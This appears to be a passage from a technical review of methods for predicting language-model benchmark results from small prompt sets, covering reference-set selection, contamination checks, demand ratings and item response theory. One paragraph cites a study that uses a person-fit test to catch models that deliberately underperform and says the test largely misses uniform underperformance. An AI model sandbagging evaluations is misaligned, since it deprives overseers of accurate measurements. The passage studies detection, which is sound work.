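where $N$ is the number of prompts in the benchmark, $k$ the number in the set and $M$ the number of models. The spread of a model's results is $\sigma$, which is 0.5 for a model that gets half the prompts right, and $\rho$ is the average correlation between two models' results. Take a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, a set of 100, 50 models and $\sigma = 0.5$. If the models' results were uncorrelated, $s$ would be 0.7 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 2.7 points, and about 6% of draws shift the average score by more than 5 points. Evaluating thousands more models would only bring $s$ down to 2.6.

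Their remedy, BestRand, needs the results of only a few past models, five by default. For a set of $k$ prompts it works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool of $4k$ prompts and collect the five models' results on it.
2. Compute each model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random sets of $k$ prompts from the pool.
4. Keep the set on which the five averages come closest to those on the whole pool.

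For a set of 100 prompts, this takes 2,000 graded answers, or no new ones if the results are already on record. Across 44 text benchmarks and six set sizes, from 2% to 50% of each benchmark, the average error was 2.92 points for BestRand and 3.47 for random sets. On ten agent benchmarks, the errors were 5.43 and 6.14 points. BestRand also had a lower error than a random set, 1.73 points against 2.01, when Ling and colleagues built the set with older models and tested it on newer ones. All the competing methods that learn from past records did worse than the random set in this test, including tinyBenchmarks at 2.27. The choice of the five models mattered little, except that using only low-scoring models was worse than using models from across the score range.

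These gains apply only partly to an assessor. If the reference set is unusually easy, past models also do unusually well on it, and the classifier learns what such results mean, so the common error that BestRand reduces largely cancels out. A set with no arithmetic prompts, or one too easy to separate strong models, is a greater risk to an assessor. BestRand does not check for these problems directly, and a set that mirrors the benchmark will include its share of prompts like R1 and R2. For an assessor, the closer counterpart to BestRand is choosing the best of 20 random sets, because that method compares sets by how well the assessor predicts from them.

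### Prompts on which models disagree

*DISCO* (Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues, 2025) selects the prompts on which past models disagree most, rather than prompts that mirror the benchmark. The paper justifies this with a result from information theory. Under simplifying assumptions, the answer to a single prompt reveals most about which model gave it, and therefore about that model's score, when the models' answers vary most. If answers are scored 0 or 1, this favours prompts that about half the models solve. For example, if four of eight models solve a prompt, learning one model's result provides 1 bit of information. If seven of eight solve it, the result provides 0.54 bits on average. If all eight solve it, the result provides no information.

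DISCO uses the probabilities that models give to the options of a multiple-choice question. For each option, it takes the highest probability that any past model assigned, then adds these up. The total is lowest when all the models favour the same option and highest when a different model confidently chooses each option. Two models that choose different wrong options count as disagreeing, even though both have a 0 in the result matrix.

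The predictor joins a model's option probabilities on the selected prompts into one list, compresses the list, and uses a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict the benchmark score. The experiments used 424 models from a public leaderboard, with older models for training and newer ones for testing. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the predictor's average error was 1.07 points, compared with 3.45 for averaging a model's results on 100 random questions.

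Most of that improvement came from recording probabilities and learning from past models. With random prompts and the same predictor, these two changes reduced the error by 1.64 points, to 1.81. Selecting prompts for disagreement removed another 0.74 points.

DISCO also depends heavily on having many past models. The rank correlation here measures how well the predicted scores put the new models in the right order, with 1 for a perfect match:

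| Past models | 3 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 382 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation on MMLU | 0.652 | 0.787 | 0.844 | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.987 |

Averaging results on 100 random questions gives 0.916 and needs no past models. With 30 or fewer past models, DISCO ranked models less accurately than this averaging did, so it is a poor fit for collections like the two that Pacchiardi and colleagues used. It also can't handle open-ended tasks such as translation, which have no fixed options to assign probabilities to.

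### Selecting from internal activity

With ten past models, a prompt's column contains only ten zeros and ones. To get more information from each model, *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records its hidden state at the last word piece of each answer. The hidden state is the long list of numbers inside the model from which it computes its output.

Hidden states from different models have different lengths and meanings, so RepCore first translates them into a common form. It converts each past model's hidden states to 4,096 numbers using a separate conversion for each model, then compresses these to 32 using a small network shared by all the models. RepCore trains both parts to predict whether the model's answer was correct. For each prompt, it then averages each of the 32 numbers across the past models. It clusters the prompts by these averages and selects the prompt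 closest to each cluster's centre as a reference prompt.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RepCore estimated scores with an average error of 4.7 points using 20 selected prompts and ten past models, compared with 6.0 points for a random set. Replacing the 32 numbers with the columns of successes and failures, while keeping everything else the same, is a better test of the selection step. Across five benchmarks, with 30 prompts, this change raised the error from 4.9 to 5.5 points. RepCore's advantage over a random set shrinks as the sets grow. With 200 prompts, its error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.3 for the random set.

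The method can only use hidden states from past models whose weights are available, which excludes most proprietary ones. The new model's weights aren't needed, because it only has to answer the selected prompts. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the hidden states of a random half of the past models and estimated the missing ones from models with similar results, the average error rose from 5.4 to 5.9 points. The error was 9.2 points when they chose prompts using only strong past models, compared with 4.9 for a mixed group.

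### Recording the text of the answers

A grade of 0 or 1 also throws away most of what the new model wrote. Two models may both fail a problem, one through a slip in the last step and the other by misreading the question. Data-kernel methods use the text of the answers instead of the grades. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, predict a model's benchmark score this way, in four steps:

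1. The new model answers a small set of prompts to which the past models' answers are on record.
2. An embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers. For a multiple-choice question, the list simply marks the chosen option.
3. For each pair of models, the method measures the distance between their answers over the whole set. It then gives each model a position in a space of eight dimensions, so that models with similar answers lie close together.
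4. A linear regression learns how the past models' benchmark scores depend on their positions, and predicts the new model's score from its position.

The method needs no grades for the new model and only overall scores for the past models. This helps when grading requires paying experts or running long programs.

The paper proves a guarantee for a simpler version of the method, which gives the new model the score of its nearest neighbour. The proof assumes that models in nearby positions have similar scores, and that any new model will have close neighbours once there are enough past models. Under these assumptions, the error can be made as small as one likes with enough past models and, when answers vary by chance, enough repeated answers per prompt. The usual alternative is to take the share of correct answers on the small set. More past models do not reduce its error, so the data-kernel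 method eventually becomes more accurate. The theorem does not specify how many past models this takes, and the assumption of close neighbours is least likely to hold for a model unlike any before it.

The experiments used up to 95 models from HELM-Lite, leaving out the new model's whole family each time. These are average errors in percentage points:

| Prompts answered | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
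| Medical exams, share correct | 42.9 | 17.7 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Medical exams, data kernel | 11.7 | 9.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics, share correct | 35.3 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Mathematics, data kernel | 14.7 | 10.5 | 8.2 | 7.0 |

On the medical exams, predicting the past models' average score for every new model gives an error of 13.1 points. Using one ungraded answer reduces that error by only 1.4 points, and its large advantage over the share correct on one prompt is mostly because a single graded answer predicts so poorly. In mathematics, grades gave better predictions from 16 prompts on. The paper reports that its methods can cut the number of prompts needed for a given accuracy by more than a factor of ten. Translation comes close to this in the published figures, with an error of 3.9 points from one ungraded answer, against 3.5 from 16 graded ones. Where grades are available, a weighted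 average of the two estimates did at least as well as the data kernel alone.

The choice of prompts matters most when there are few of them. Helm and colleagues draw many random sets, compute the past models' positions from each, and keep the set whose positions best explain the past models' scores. With eight prompts from one mathematics subject, the chosen set gave smaller errors than the average random set, but the benefit shrank as the sets grew. Like BestRand and the best of 20, this procedure draws sets at random and uses past models only to choose among them.

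Both this paper and its successor predict benchmark scores, not results on single prompts. The eight coordinates could also replace the 100 zeros and ones as the model description $g(m)$ in an assessor. With few past models, this shorter description might reduce overfitting, but that would need testing.

### When models answered different prompts

The data-kernel method can compare two models only on prompts that both have answered. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm and colleagues remove this requirement by also comparing the prompts. The similarity between models $i$ and $j$ becomes

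$$A_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{q} k_Q(p,q)\; k_R\big(m_i(p),\, m_j(q)\big)}{\sum_{p}\sum_{q} k_Q(p,q)}$$

where $p$ runs over the prompts that model $i$ answered and $q$ over those that model $j$ answered. The function $k_Q$ measures how similar two prompts are, and $k_R$ how similar the two answers are. The formula is a weighted average of answer similarity in which pairs of similar prompts count most. If $k_Q$ is 1 for identical prompts and 0 for all others, only shared prompts count, as in the earlier method.

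The new method uses cross-validation on past models to set a similarity threshold for pairs of prompts. A theorem shows that, with enough past models, its error is no larger than the earlier method's, whatever share of prompts the models have in common. This follows because cross-validation can choose the earlier method as one of its options. The theorem also shows that when models have no prompts in common, the earlier method can do no better than predict the average score, while the new one does strictly better if a model's answers carry some information about its score.

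In the experiments, each model answered its own random prompts from every task. With one prompt per task, the predictions had an average error of 7.0 points on 16 tasks from the Every Eval Ever repository. Using the share of correct answers as the estimate gave an error of 22.4 points with one prompt per task and 8.1 with eight, which is the basis for the paper's claim of up to eight times fewer prompts. "One prompt" is slightly misleading, since the prediction for each task uses the model's answers from all 16. The results were weaker on 18 HELM-Lite tasks, where the predictions had an error of 13.7 points with one prompt per task and 10.9 with eight. With eight prompts, the share of correct answers was more accurate, with an error of 9.2 points, and combining the two estimates reduced the error to 7.3.

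### Memorised reference prompts

A fixed, public reference set may end up in the training data of later models. If 100 questions leak from a benchmark of 14,000, memorising them can raise a model's benchmark score by at most 0.7 points. But if those 100 questions are the reference set, memorising them distorts every prediction the assessor makes. In the earlier invented example with three reference prompts, Model F failed the prompt most similar to the target, and the assessor gave it a 35% chance of success. If Model F had memorised the answer to that prompt, the same weights would have given 80%.

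Memorised prompts are also less useful for telling models apart. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that leaked questions have lower difficulty and discrimination. As more models memorise a prompt, its column fills with ones and becomes similar to R1's.

One way to detect whether a model has memorised the reference prompts is to rewrite each prompt so that it tests the same skill in different words. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares results on the original and rewritten versions. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, so a better result on the original suggests that the model memorised the published text. This comparison separates memorisation from skill more clearly than comparing old and new models does, because newer models are both more capable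 and more likely to have seen the prompts.

For example, suppose a model gets different results on 25 of 100 pairs of original and rewritten prompts, and in 20 of those it solves only the original. If both versions were equally hard, the model would solve only the original in 20 or more of the 25 by chance about once in 500 tests. The rewriting may have made some prompts harder, so models that predate the reference set's publication should take the same test as a control.

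According to its title, the study finds that leaks rarely change the order of models on a leaderboard. That is less reassuring for an assessor, whose probabilities have to be accurate even when the order of models is unaffected.

*Excess Separability* (2026) describes another test, which requires access to the model's word probabilities. If a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's questions in their published order than in shuffled orders, it was probably trained on the file. This test misses questions that entered the training data one at a time or reworded. Neither method quite proves that a score is inflated, because a model can memorize a question without using that memory to answer it.

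The pattern of reference results may also reveal a leak. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a person-fit test, which flags results that don't fit a model's overall ability, to catch models that deliberately underperform. It catches those that fail selectively but largely misses those that do worse on everything. The test should also catch a model that has memorised a few hard prompts, because it will solve those while failing easier ones. It should miss a model that has memorised the whole set, because the results will fit a model of high ability.

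### Replacing prompts

The obvious remedy is to change the reference prompts from time to time, but results on the old and new sets are then not comparable, because 70 correct answers out of 100 mean something different on a harder set. Changing the prompts also causes a problem for an assessor, because each column of its input corresponds to a particular reference prompt, and replacing that prompt changes what the column represents.

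The replacements that take the least compute are other prompts already in the result matrix. The past models' grades on them are already recorded, so only the small classifier needs retraining. One can also prepare several reference sets, each with its own assessor, keep them private, and use them in turn. This prevents developers from deliberately training on the reference set, but it does not help if the whole benchmark was public and has already leaked.

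New, unpublished prompts give better protection, but someone has to run past models on them, and some of those models no longer exist. Replacing only part of the set at a time reduces this work. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) recommends keeping some anchor prompts in both sets and holding their estimated properties constant, which puts results from the old and new sets on a common scale. An assessor whose input is a model's position on that scale, rather than a list of separate results, can stay unchanged when the other prompts change. The anchors need regular checks for memorisation because they stay in use longest.

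A rewritten prompt can also replace the original in its column if we assume that both are equally hard. The past models' grades then still apply, and the classifier needs no retraining. We can test that assumption by running both versions on a few past models that are still available.

The product-kernel method makes rotation even easier because past models don't have to answer the fresh prompts. It can compare the new model's answers to those prompts with past models' answers to similar old prompts. The models' positions still have to be recomputed and the regression fitted again.

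## Turning a prompt into features

A classifier needs a prompt's text converted into a list of numbers, called features. If two prompts have the same features, an assessor has to give a model the same chance of success on both. The choice of features therefore limits accuracy in a way that a better classifier can't fix.

For example, "What is 37 × 46?" and "What is 37,482,915 × 46,190,273?" mean almost the same thing, but many older language models could answer only the first. Long multiplication takes 4 single-digit products for the first and 64 for the second.

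### Four ways to describe a text

The simplest features are word counts, with one number for each word in the vocabulary. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure how often each word occurs in the prompt relative to how common it is in the training prompts. Word counts ignore order, so "every poet is a liar" and "every liar is a poet" get the same counts. The two multiplication questions differ only in their numbers, and the training prompts probably contain few or none of those numbers, so the counts don't capture how large the numbers are.

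Word2Vec and FastText give each word a vector, a fixed list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a prompt gives one vector for the whole prompt. "Doctor" and "physician" get similar vectors, whereas word counts treat them as unrelated. The average still ignores word order, and in a long prompt one decisive "not" barely changes it. Word2Vec has no vector for a number that was missing from its training text. FastText can build one from fragments of the written number, but that vector may not reflect the number's size.

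A modern text embedding comes from a neural network that processes the whole passage, so word order and context affect it. It places texts with similar meanings close together, which is ideal for search but also puts the two multiplication questions close together. The embedding may contain some information about the number of digits, and a classifier trained on enough arithmetic examples might learn to detect it, but that would not help the classifier judge the length of a logical argument.

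Similarity features replace the embedding with its cosine similarity to each reference prompt, so they can't contain any information that the embeddings lack. Suppose the new model solved a short multiplication in the reference set and failed a long one. If a long target question has a similarity of 0.90 to the short one and 0.92 to the long one, the similarities give little basis for predicting which result applies. They are also of little use for a target that resembles none of the reference prompts.

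Adding the number of digits as a feature separates the two questions, but every new kind of prompt would need its own feature, and someone would have to think of it beforehand.

### How these features compared

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the first three kinds using specific assessors. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large generally gave the highest AUC in distribution. Results on withheld datasets were mixed, and the OpenAI embeddings often did worse than simpler features such as Word2Vec. A plausible reason is that a rich embedding lets the classifier recognise which dataset a prompt comes from and learn how often the model succeeds on that dataset. This helps it predict results on new prompts from the same dataset but can mislead it on prompts from other datasets.

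The full embedding has 3,072 numbers, but OpenAI trained it to remain usable when its last numbers are removed. In distribution, AUC levelled off at 1,024 numbers, so the generic assessors use that many. On withheld datasets, AUC varied irregularly with the embedding's length, though it peaked most often around 1,024.

More training prompts of the same kind would probably not have helped much. On KindsOfReasoning, cutting the training set from about 20,000 prompts to 3,000 only slightly changed the AUC of the specific assessors, except on the split that withheld arithmetic, where some predictions got clearly better and others clearly worse.

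For the generic assessors, the selection procedure chose similarities on seven of the nine prompt splits and raw embeddings on the other two. There are fewer similarities than embedding dimensions, and each similarity corresponds to one of the model's reference results. The validation prompts always came from the training datasets, even on splits that held out other datasets for testing, so these choices are evidence only about datasets seen in training.

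### Rating what a prompt demands

Another option is to describe what makes a prompt hard instead of what it is about. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this by having a language model rate each prompt on written scales. *Nature* published a revised version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), under the same title. The rated collection of prompts is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It has 19 scales:

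| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one knows; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
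| Other sources of difficulty (3) | Atypicality; volume; unguessability |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, so it partly measures whether a model could have memorised the answer. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need. A prompt with ten easy additions has a higher volume than a prompt with one, but demands the same level of quantitative reasoning. Unguessability is the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four options.

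All the scales except unguessability run from 0 to 5+, and their instructions describe each level and give three example questions for it. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for modelling other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. To make a 4 mean roughly the same on every scale, the designers assumed that about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, or one in 1,000 at level 4. They did not calibrate this rule of thumb by testing people.

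A rater who follows the instructions should now give the longer multiplication question a higher volume, because a person needs far more time to answer it.

The rated collection has 16,108 prompts from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers presented at 2024 conferences. GPT-4o rated every prompt on the 18 scales other than unguessability, which makes 289,944 ratings.

### Checking the ratings against people

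Five of the paper's authors checked the method on 900 ratings, 50 per scale, with three people rating each prompt. They discussed ratings that differed by two levels or more and settled the rest by majority. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that compares the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones. It equals 1 when all raters agree, and values above 0.7 usually count as good. Agreement averaged 0.83 among the people before discussion, and 0.86 between their final ratings and GPT-4o's, with a range of 0.75 to 0.94 across scales.

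This shows that people who know the scales well can apply them consistently and that GPT-4o applies them in much the same way. It doesn't show whether outsiders would be as consistent. GPT-4o and the people also disagreed widely on some questions. For one about the results of fertilisation, the people agreed on a score of 0 for applied science, while GPT-4o gave it a 4.

The ratings were fairly stable when a question changed in a trivial way. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again. Agreement with the original ratings averaged 0.92, though it was only 0.74 for everyday knowledge.

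### Predictions from the ratings

The study then tested 15 language models, from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to o1, and trained three kinds of specific assessor for each. The first two were random forests, one using the 19 numbers and the other using averaged GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector similar to Word2Vec. The third was Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success from the text of the prompt.

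The table gives average AUCs, with stronger language models counting more. In brackets is the expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed success rates:

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | Left-out tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| GloVe vectors | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
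| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings matched the fine-tuned model in AUC and were much better calibrated. Once the prompts had ratings, training took 4 seconds on a laptop for each language model, compared with 300 hours on a GPU for the fine-tuned Llama. The ratings had the highest AUC when the study left out whole tasks, and their lead was larger when it left out whole benchmarks.

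The GloVe assessor did worse than chance on left-out benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.398 for GPT-4o. Even a predictor that has learned nothing useful can score below chance if one pools its predictions from all the left-out benchmarks. Leaving out a hard benchmark raises the success rate in the remaining training data, so the predictor gives hard prompts a higher probability of success than easy ones.

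These results don't show whether ratings beat a modern text embedding, because GloVe is an older method. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that OpenAI's embeddings outperformed averaged word vectors in distribution but often did worse on new datasets, so it's hard to guess how those embeddings would have done here. The fine-tuned Llama is a stronger baseline than GloVe because it processes the whole text in order.

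The ratings also worked less well for the reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. When Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks, AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1. They attribute this partly to a shortage of very hard prompts. The scale stops at 5+, and o1 answered 84% of the collection correctly. For stronger models, they propose a second scale from 5 to 10+, only for prompts rated 5+ on the first.

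The supplement also describes a single assessor for all 15 models, which took the model's name as an extra input. It did about as well as the specific assessors, with AUCs of 0.838, 0.812 and 0.735, but it can't predict results for a model whose name was not in the training data. Replacing the name with reference results would solve this. The 19 ratings would then serve as $f(p)$, and with 100 reference results each training row would have 119 numbers instead of 1,124.

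### Why ratings might carry over to new datasets

Zhou and colleagues argue that their scales describe a wide variety of tasks in the same terms, so the classifier relies less on patterns that hold only in the training datasets. A 4 for logical reasoning should mean the same in chemistry and in law. An embedding, by contrast, may group a prompt with other chemistry questions. If those in the training data were hard, the classifier learns that chemistry is hard and will be wrong about easy chemistry questions.

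The ratings differ from the embeddings in other ways too. They are fewer, they come from a powerful language model, and people can read them. The supplement's additional experiments help to separate these explanations. All the figures are AUCs:

| Features | Familiar tasks | Left-out tasks | Left-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader scales | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
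| The six most useful scales | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Atypicality, volume and unguessability only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| All except those three | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Bloom's levels of learning | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
| Six types of task | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |
| All 19, rated by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.803 | 0.764 | 0.714 |

Features that are easy to understand don't always predict well. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use, sorts questions by whether they require recall, comprehension, analysis and so on. Another set of labels sorts prompts into six types of task, including summarising and retrieving information. GPT-4o assigned these labels too, but they predicted poorly even on familiar tasks. They describe the kind of work a prompt requires but give little information about how hard it is. A single overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o reached 0.729 on familiar tasks and 0.699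 on left-out benchmarks. Much of what carries over to new benchmarks therefore seems to be difficulty, and the separate scales add to it.

Using few features may help. Cutting the 19 numbers to six lowered predictive performance by 0.028 on familiar tasks but by only 0.005 on left-out benchmarks, so most of what the other 13 added helped only on familiar tasks. The comparison slightly overstates how well the six do, because Zhou and colleagues chose them using assessors trained on all the benchmarks, including those they later left out. The most useful scales differ between model families. Logical reasoning was among the top five for OpenAI's and Meta's models but outside the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models.

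The three scales for other sources of difficulty, which cover whether a question is multiple-choice, long or commonly found online, predicted surprisingly well by themselves on familiar tasks. But their AUC fell by about 0.10 on left-out benchmarks, slightly more than the full set's did, and removing them from the full set lowered its AUC on those benchmarks by only 0.016. The transfer therefore doesn't come mainly from the format of the questions.

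The choice of classifier explains little of the advantage over the fine-tuned Llama. Even plain logistic regression on the 19 numbers had an AUC of 0.710 on left-out benchmarks, compared with 0.692 for the fine-tuned Llama.

The rater matters more. The last row of the table gives a fairly direct comparison, because the rater was Llama 3.1 8B and the fine-tuned assessor was a slightly different version of the same model. Fine-tuning gave better AUCs on familiar tasks (0.840 against 0.803) and left-out tasks (0.788 against 0.764). Using Llama as a rater was better only on left-out benchmarks, by 0.022. So a good part of GPT-4o's advantage over the fine-tuned Llama comes from GPT-4o being a much stronger model. But the better calibration seems to come from the ratings, since it persisted with the weak rater in all three tests.

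GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models when its own ratings were used, with an AUC of 0.882. It was also the most predictable when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating, with an AUC of 0.876, and for the GloVe and Llama assessors, which used no ratings. This suggests that GPT-4o's ratings don't rely on information about its own abilities to predict success.

The experiments support a narrower version of the argument. Ratings transfer between datasets because they measure how much a prompt demands on a scale that means the same thing in each, but predictions based on them are still less accurate on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that training prompts covering more combinations of demands would restore the lost accuracy.

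### What the ratings cost

An assessor is supposed to avoid running a large language model, but rating a prompt requires a separate run of one for each scale. GPT-4o reasoned in writing before giving each rating, with a limit of 1,000 tokens, so 18 ratings can take up to 18,000 tokens. That may well be more than the new model would need to answer the prompt. An embedding takes one pass through a much smaller network.

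Ratings don't depend on the model being tested, so a benchmark's ratings only have to be paid for once, while the cost of running the benchmark recurs with each new model. Having people do the rating is far more expensive. The raters in the study needed 30 to 60 minutes for 50 prompts on one scale, so rating the whole collection once by hand would take roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours.

This reply works for a fixed benchmark but not for prompts from a product's users. Each of those prompts is new, needs its own ratings and may never recur. It's then cheaper to run the model and look at the answer, unless a wrong answer would do harm or the task has many steps.

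Two changes reduce the cost of rating. Using only the six most useful scales cuts the number of ratings by about two thirds. Using a small rater such as Llama 3.1 8B makes each rating cheaper but lowers AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. DeepSeek-V3 came within 0.01 of GPT-4o on all three tests, and its weights are public, so anyone can keep a copy and continue using it if a provider retires it. Otherwise, prompts added later would need a different rater, whose ratings may be slightly higher or lower than the stored ones.

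### Which features to use

When there are few past models and the target prompts come from familiar datasets, similarities to the reference prompts are a sensible first choice of features. They require only one embedding per prompt. A logistic regression should also receive each similarity multiplied by the model's result on that reference prompt. If the prompts differ mainly in a property the embedding barely captures, such as the number of digits, that property is worth adding as a feature by hand.

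Demand ratings are the best-supported features when the records cover many datasets and the target is a new one. That evidence comes from specific assessors, so one should check whether the advantage holds when the model is described by its reference results. The check has to use validation prompts from datasets left out of training, because ordinary validation tends to favour embeddings. Averaged word vectors take almost no effort to add to the comparison, and in tests by Pacchiardi and colleagues they often beat the OpenAI embeddings on new datasets.

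Ratings are also the better choice when someone has to justify a prediction. Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on each scale as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only prompts where no other demand is higher. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. A typical school mathematics problem from GSM8K has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model solved 90.5% of the GSM8K problems. It solved only 13.3% of the olympiad problems in the hard part of OlymMATH, which have demands around 4 and 5. GPQA, a set of science questions, demands less reasoning than the easy part of OlymMATH, but the model scored slightly lower on it (59.1% against 61.8%). Judging by the ratings, this is because GPQA requires much more knowledge of natural and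 applied science.

Such comparisons can replace the trained classifier. The supplement tests a formula that converts the gap between ability $a_i$ and demand $d_i$ on each scale into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-(a_i-d_i)})$, and combines the results in an average that gives low values extra weight. In the version with the highest AUC, one 0 and eighteen 1s average to about 0.81, compared with 0.95 in a plain average, so a model with one large shortfall can still get a high prediction if it is strong on the other scales. That version had an average AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.839 for the random forest on familiar tasks, and its calibration error was about ten times as large. The weaker performance may be acceptable where the reasons for a prediction matter more than the exact probability.

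## Predictors built on ability and difficulty

The classifiers described so far have to learn from data how reference results and prompt features combine. Item response theory (IRT) fixes the form of that combination in advance. It reduces the new model's reference results to one number, its ability $\theta$, and the target prompt to another, its difficulty $z$. In the simplest version, which Georg Rasch devised for intelligence and attainment tests, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

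$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta - z), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A model has an even chance on a prompt whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 73% chance on a prompt one unit easier.

### From three answers to a prediction

Suppose the reference prompts have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a new model gets the first two right and the third wrong. For a given ability, the probability of exactly these results is

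$$\sigma(\theta+1)\cdot\sigma(\theta)\cdot\big(1-\sigma(\theta-1)\big)$$

The usual estimate is the $\theta$ that makes this product largest. At that $\theta$, the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number, two. This happens at $\theta = 0.80$, where the chances of success on the three prompts are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which sum to 2.00. For a new prompt with a predicted difficulty of 0.5, the model's chance of success is then $\sigma(0.80 - 0.5)$, or about 0.57.

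Three answers are far too few for a reliable estimate. The standard error of $\theta$ is about 1.3, so an approximate 95% range for $\theta$ runs from −1.8 to 3.4. Over that range, the prediction for the new prompt varies from 0.09 to 0.95. If the model had solved all three prompts, $\theta$ would have no finite estimate, because a higher value would always fit better.

The common remedy is to assume beforehand that abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three correct answers then give an ability of 0.93. The original result of two correct out of three gives 0.30 instead of 0.80, which lowers the prediction for the new prompt from 0.57 to 0.45. The assumption matters less as the number of answers grows.

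When models answer the same prompts, each model's Rasch ability depends only on how many it gets right. A model that failed the easiest prompt and solved the two harder ones would also get 0.80. Like a logistic regression without product terms, the Rasch model ranks models in the same order on every prompt.

### Discrimination, guessing and several abilities

Two common extensions give each prompt more properties. Discrimination $d$ is the steepness introduced earlier, and guessing $g$ is the chance of success for a model with no ability at all. For the same model and prompt, they change the prediction as follows:

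| Version | Formula | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Rasch | $\sigma(\theta - z)$ | 0.57 |
| With discrimination, $d = 2$ | $\sigma(d(\theta - z))$ | 0.65 |
| With guessing too, $g = 0.25$ | $g + (1-g)\,\sigma(d(\theta - z))$ | 0.73 |

These properties are hard to estimate from few models. If every past model above some level of ability solves a prompt and every model below it fails, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite, and with a dozen models this can easily happen by chance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* measured the problem on safety benchmarks by splitting its models in half. It picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. Only 28% of the discrimination remained on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely raised these figures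 to 68% and 76%.

With that safeguard and up to 192 models, discrimination was worth including. It varied roughly tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks. A guessing parameter improved the fit on only one benchmark, and only according to the more lenient of two criteria.

Another extension gives each model several abilities:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\alpha_1\theta_1 + \alpha_2\theta_2 + \dots - \beta)$$

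The weights $\alpha$ describe how much a prompt depends on each ability, and $\beta$ acts as its difficulty. Suppose Model G has abilities of 1.5 in arithmetic and −0.5 in law, and Model H has 0 and 1. On a pure arithmetic prompt with $\beta = 0.5$, G has a 73% chance of answering correctly and H has 38%. On a pure law prompt with the same $\beta$, G has 27% and H has 62%. The models' ranking can now change from prompt to prompt, as it could in the logistic regression with products.

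### Learning difficulty from the text

Estimating the difficulties is called calibration. It normally alternates between averaging over the abilities the past models might have and adjusting each prompt's difficulty to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. A new prompt has no recorded answers, so many models would have to answer it before it could be calibrated.

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) avoid this with what they call amortized calibration. They compute each prompt's difficulty from its embedding with a linear formula, and the second step adjusts the formula's weights instead of the separate difficulties. Once the weights are fixed, a new prompt's difficulty can be computed from its embedding alone. The embeddings come from Llama 3 8B and have 4,096 numbers each. They fitted one formula per dataset and one for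 all the datasets together, and put a short description of the dataset before each question to give the shared formula some context.

Truong and colleagues' data covers 172 models and 217,268 questions from 22 datasets in the HELM collections, including mathematics, medical exams, toxicity detection and safety. They later published a version with 183 models and 78,712 questions, and the main results barely changed.

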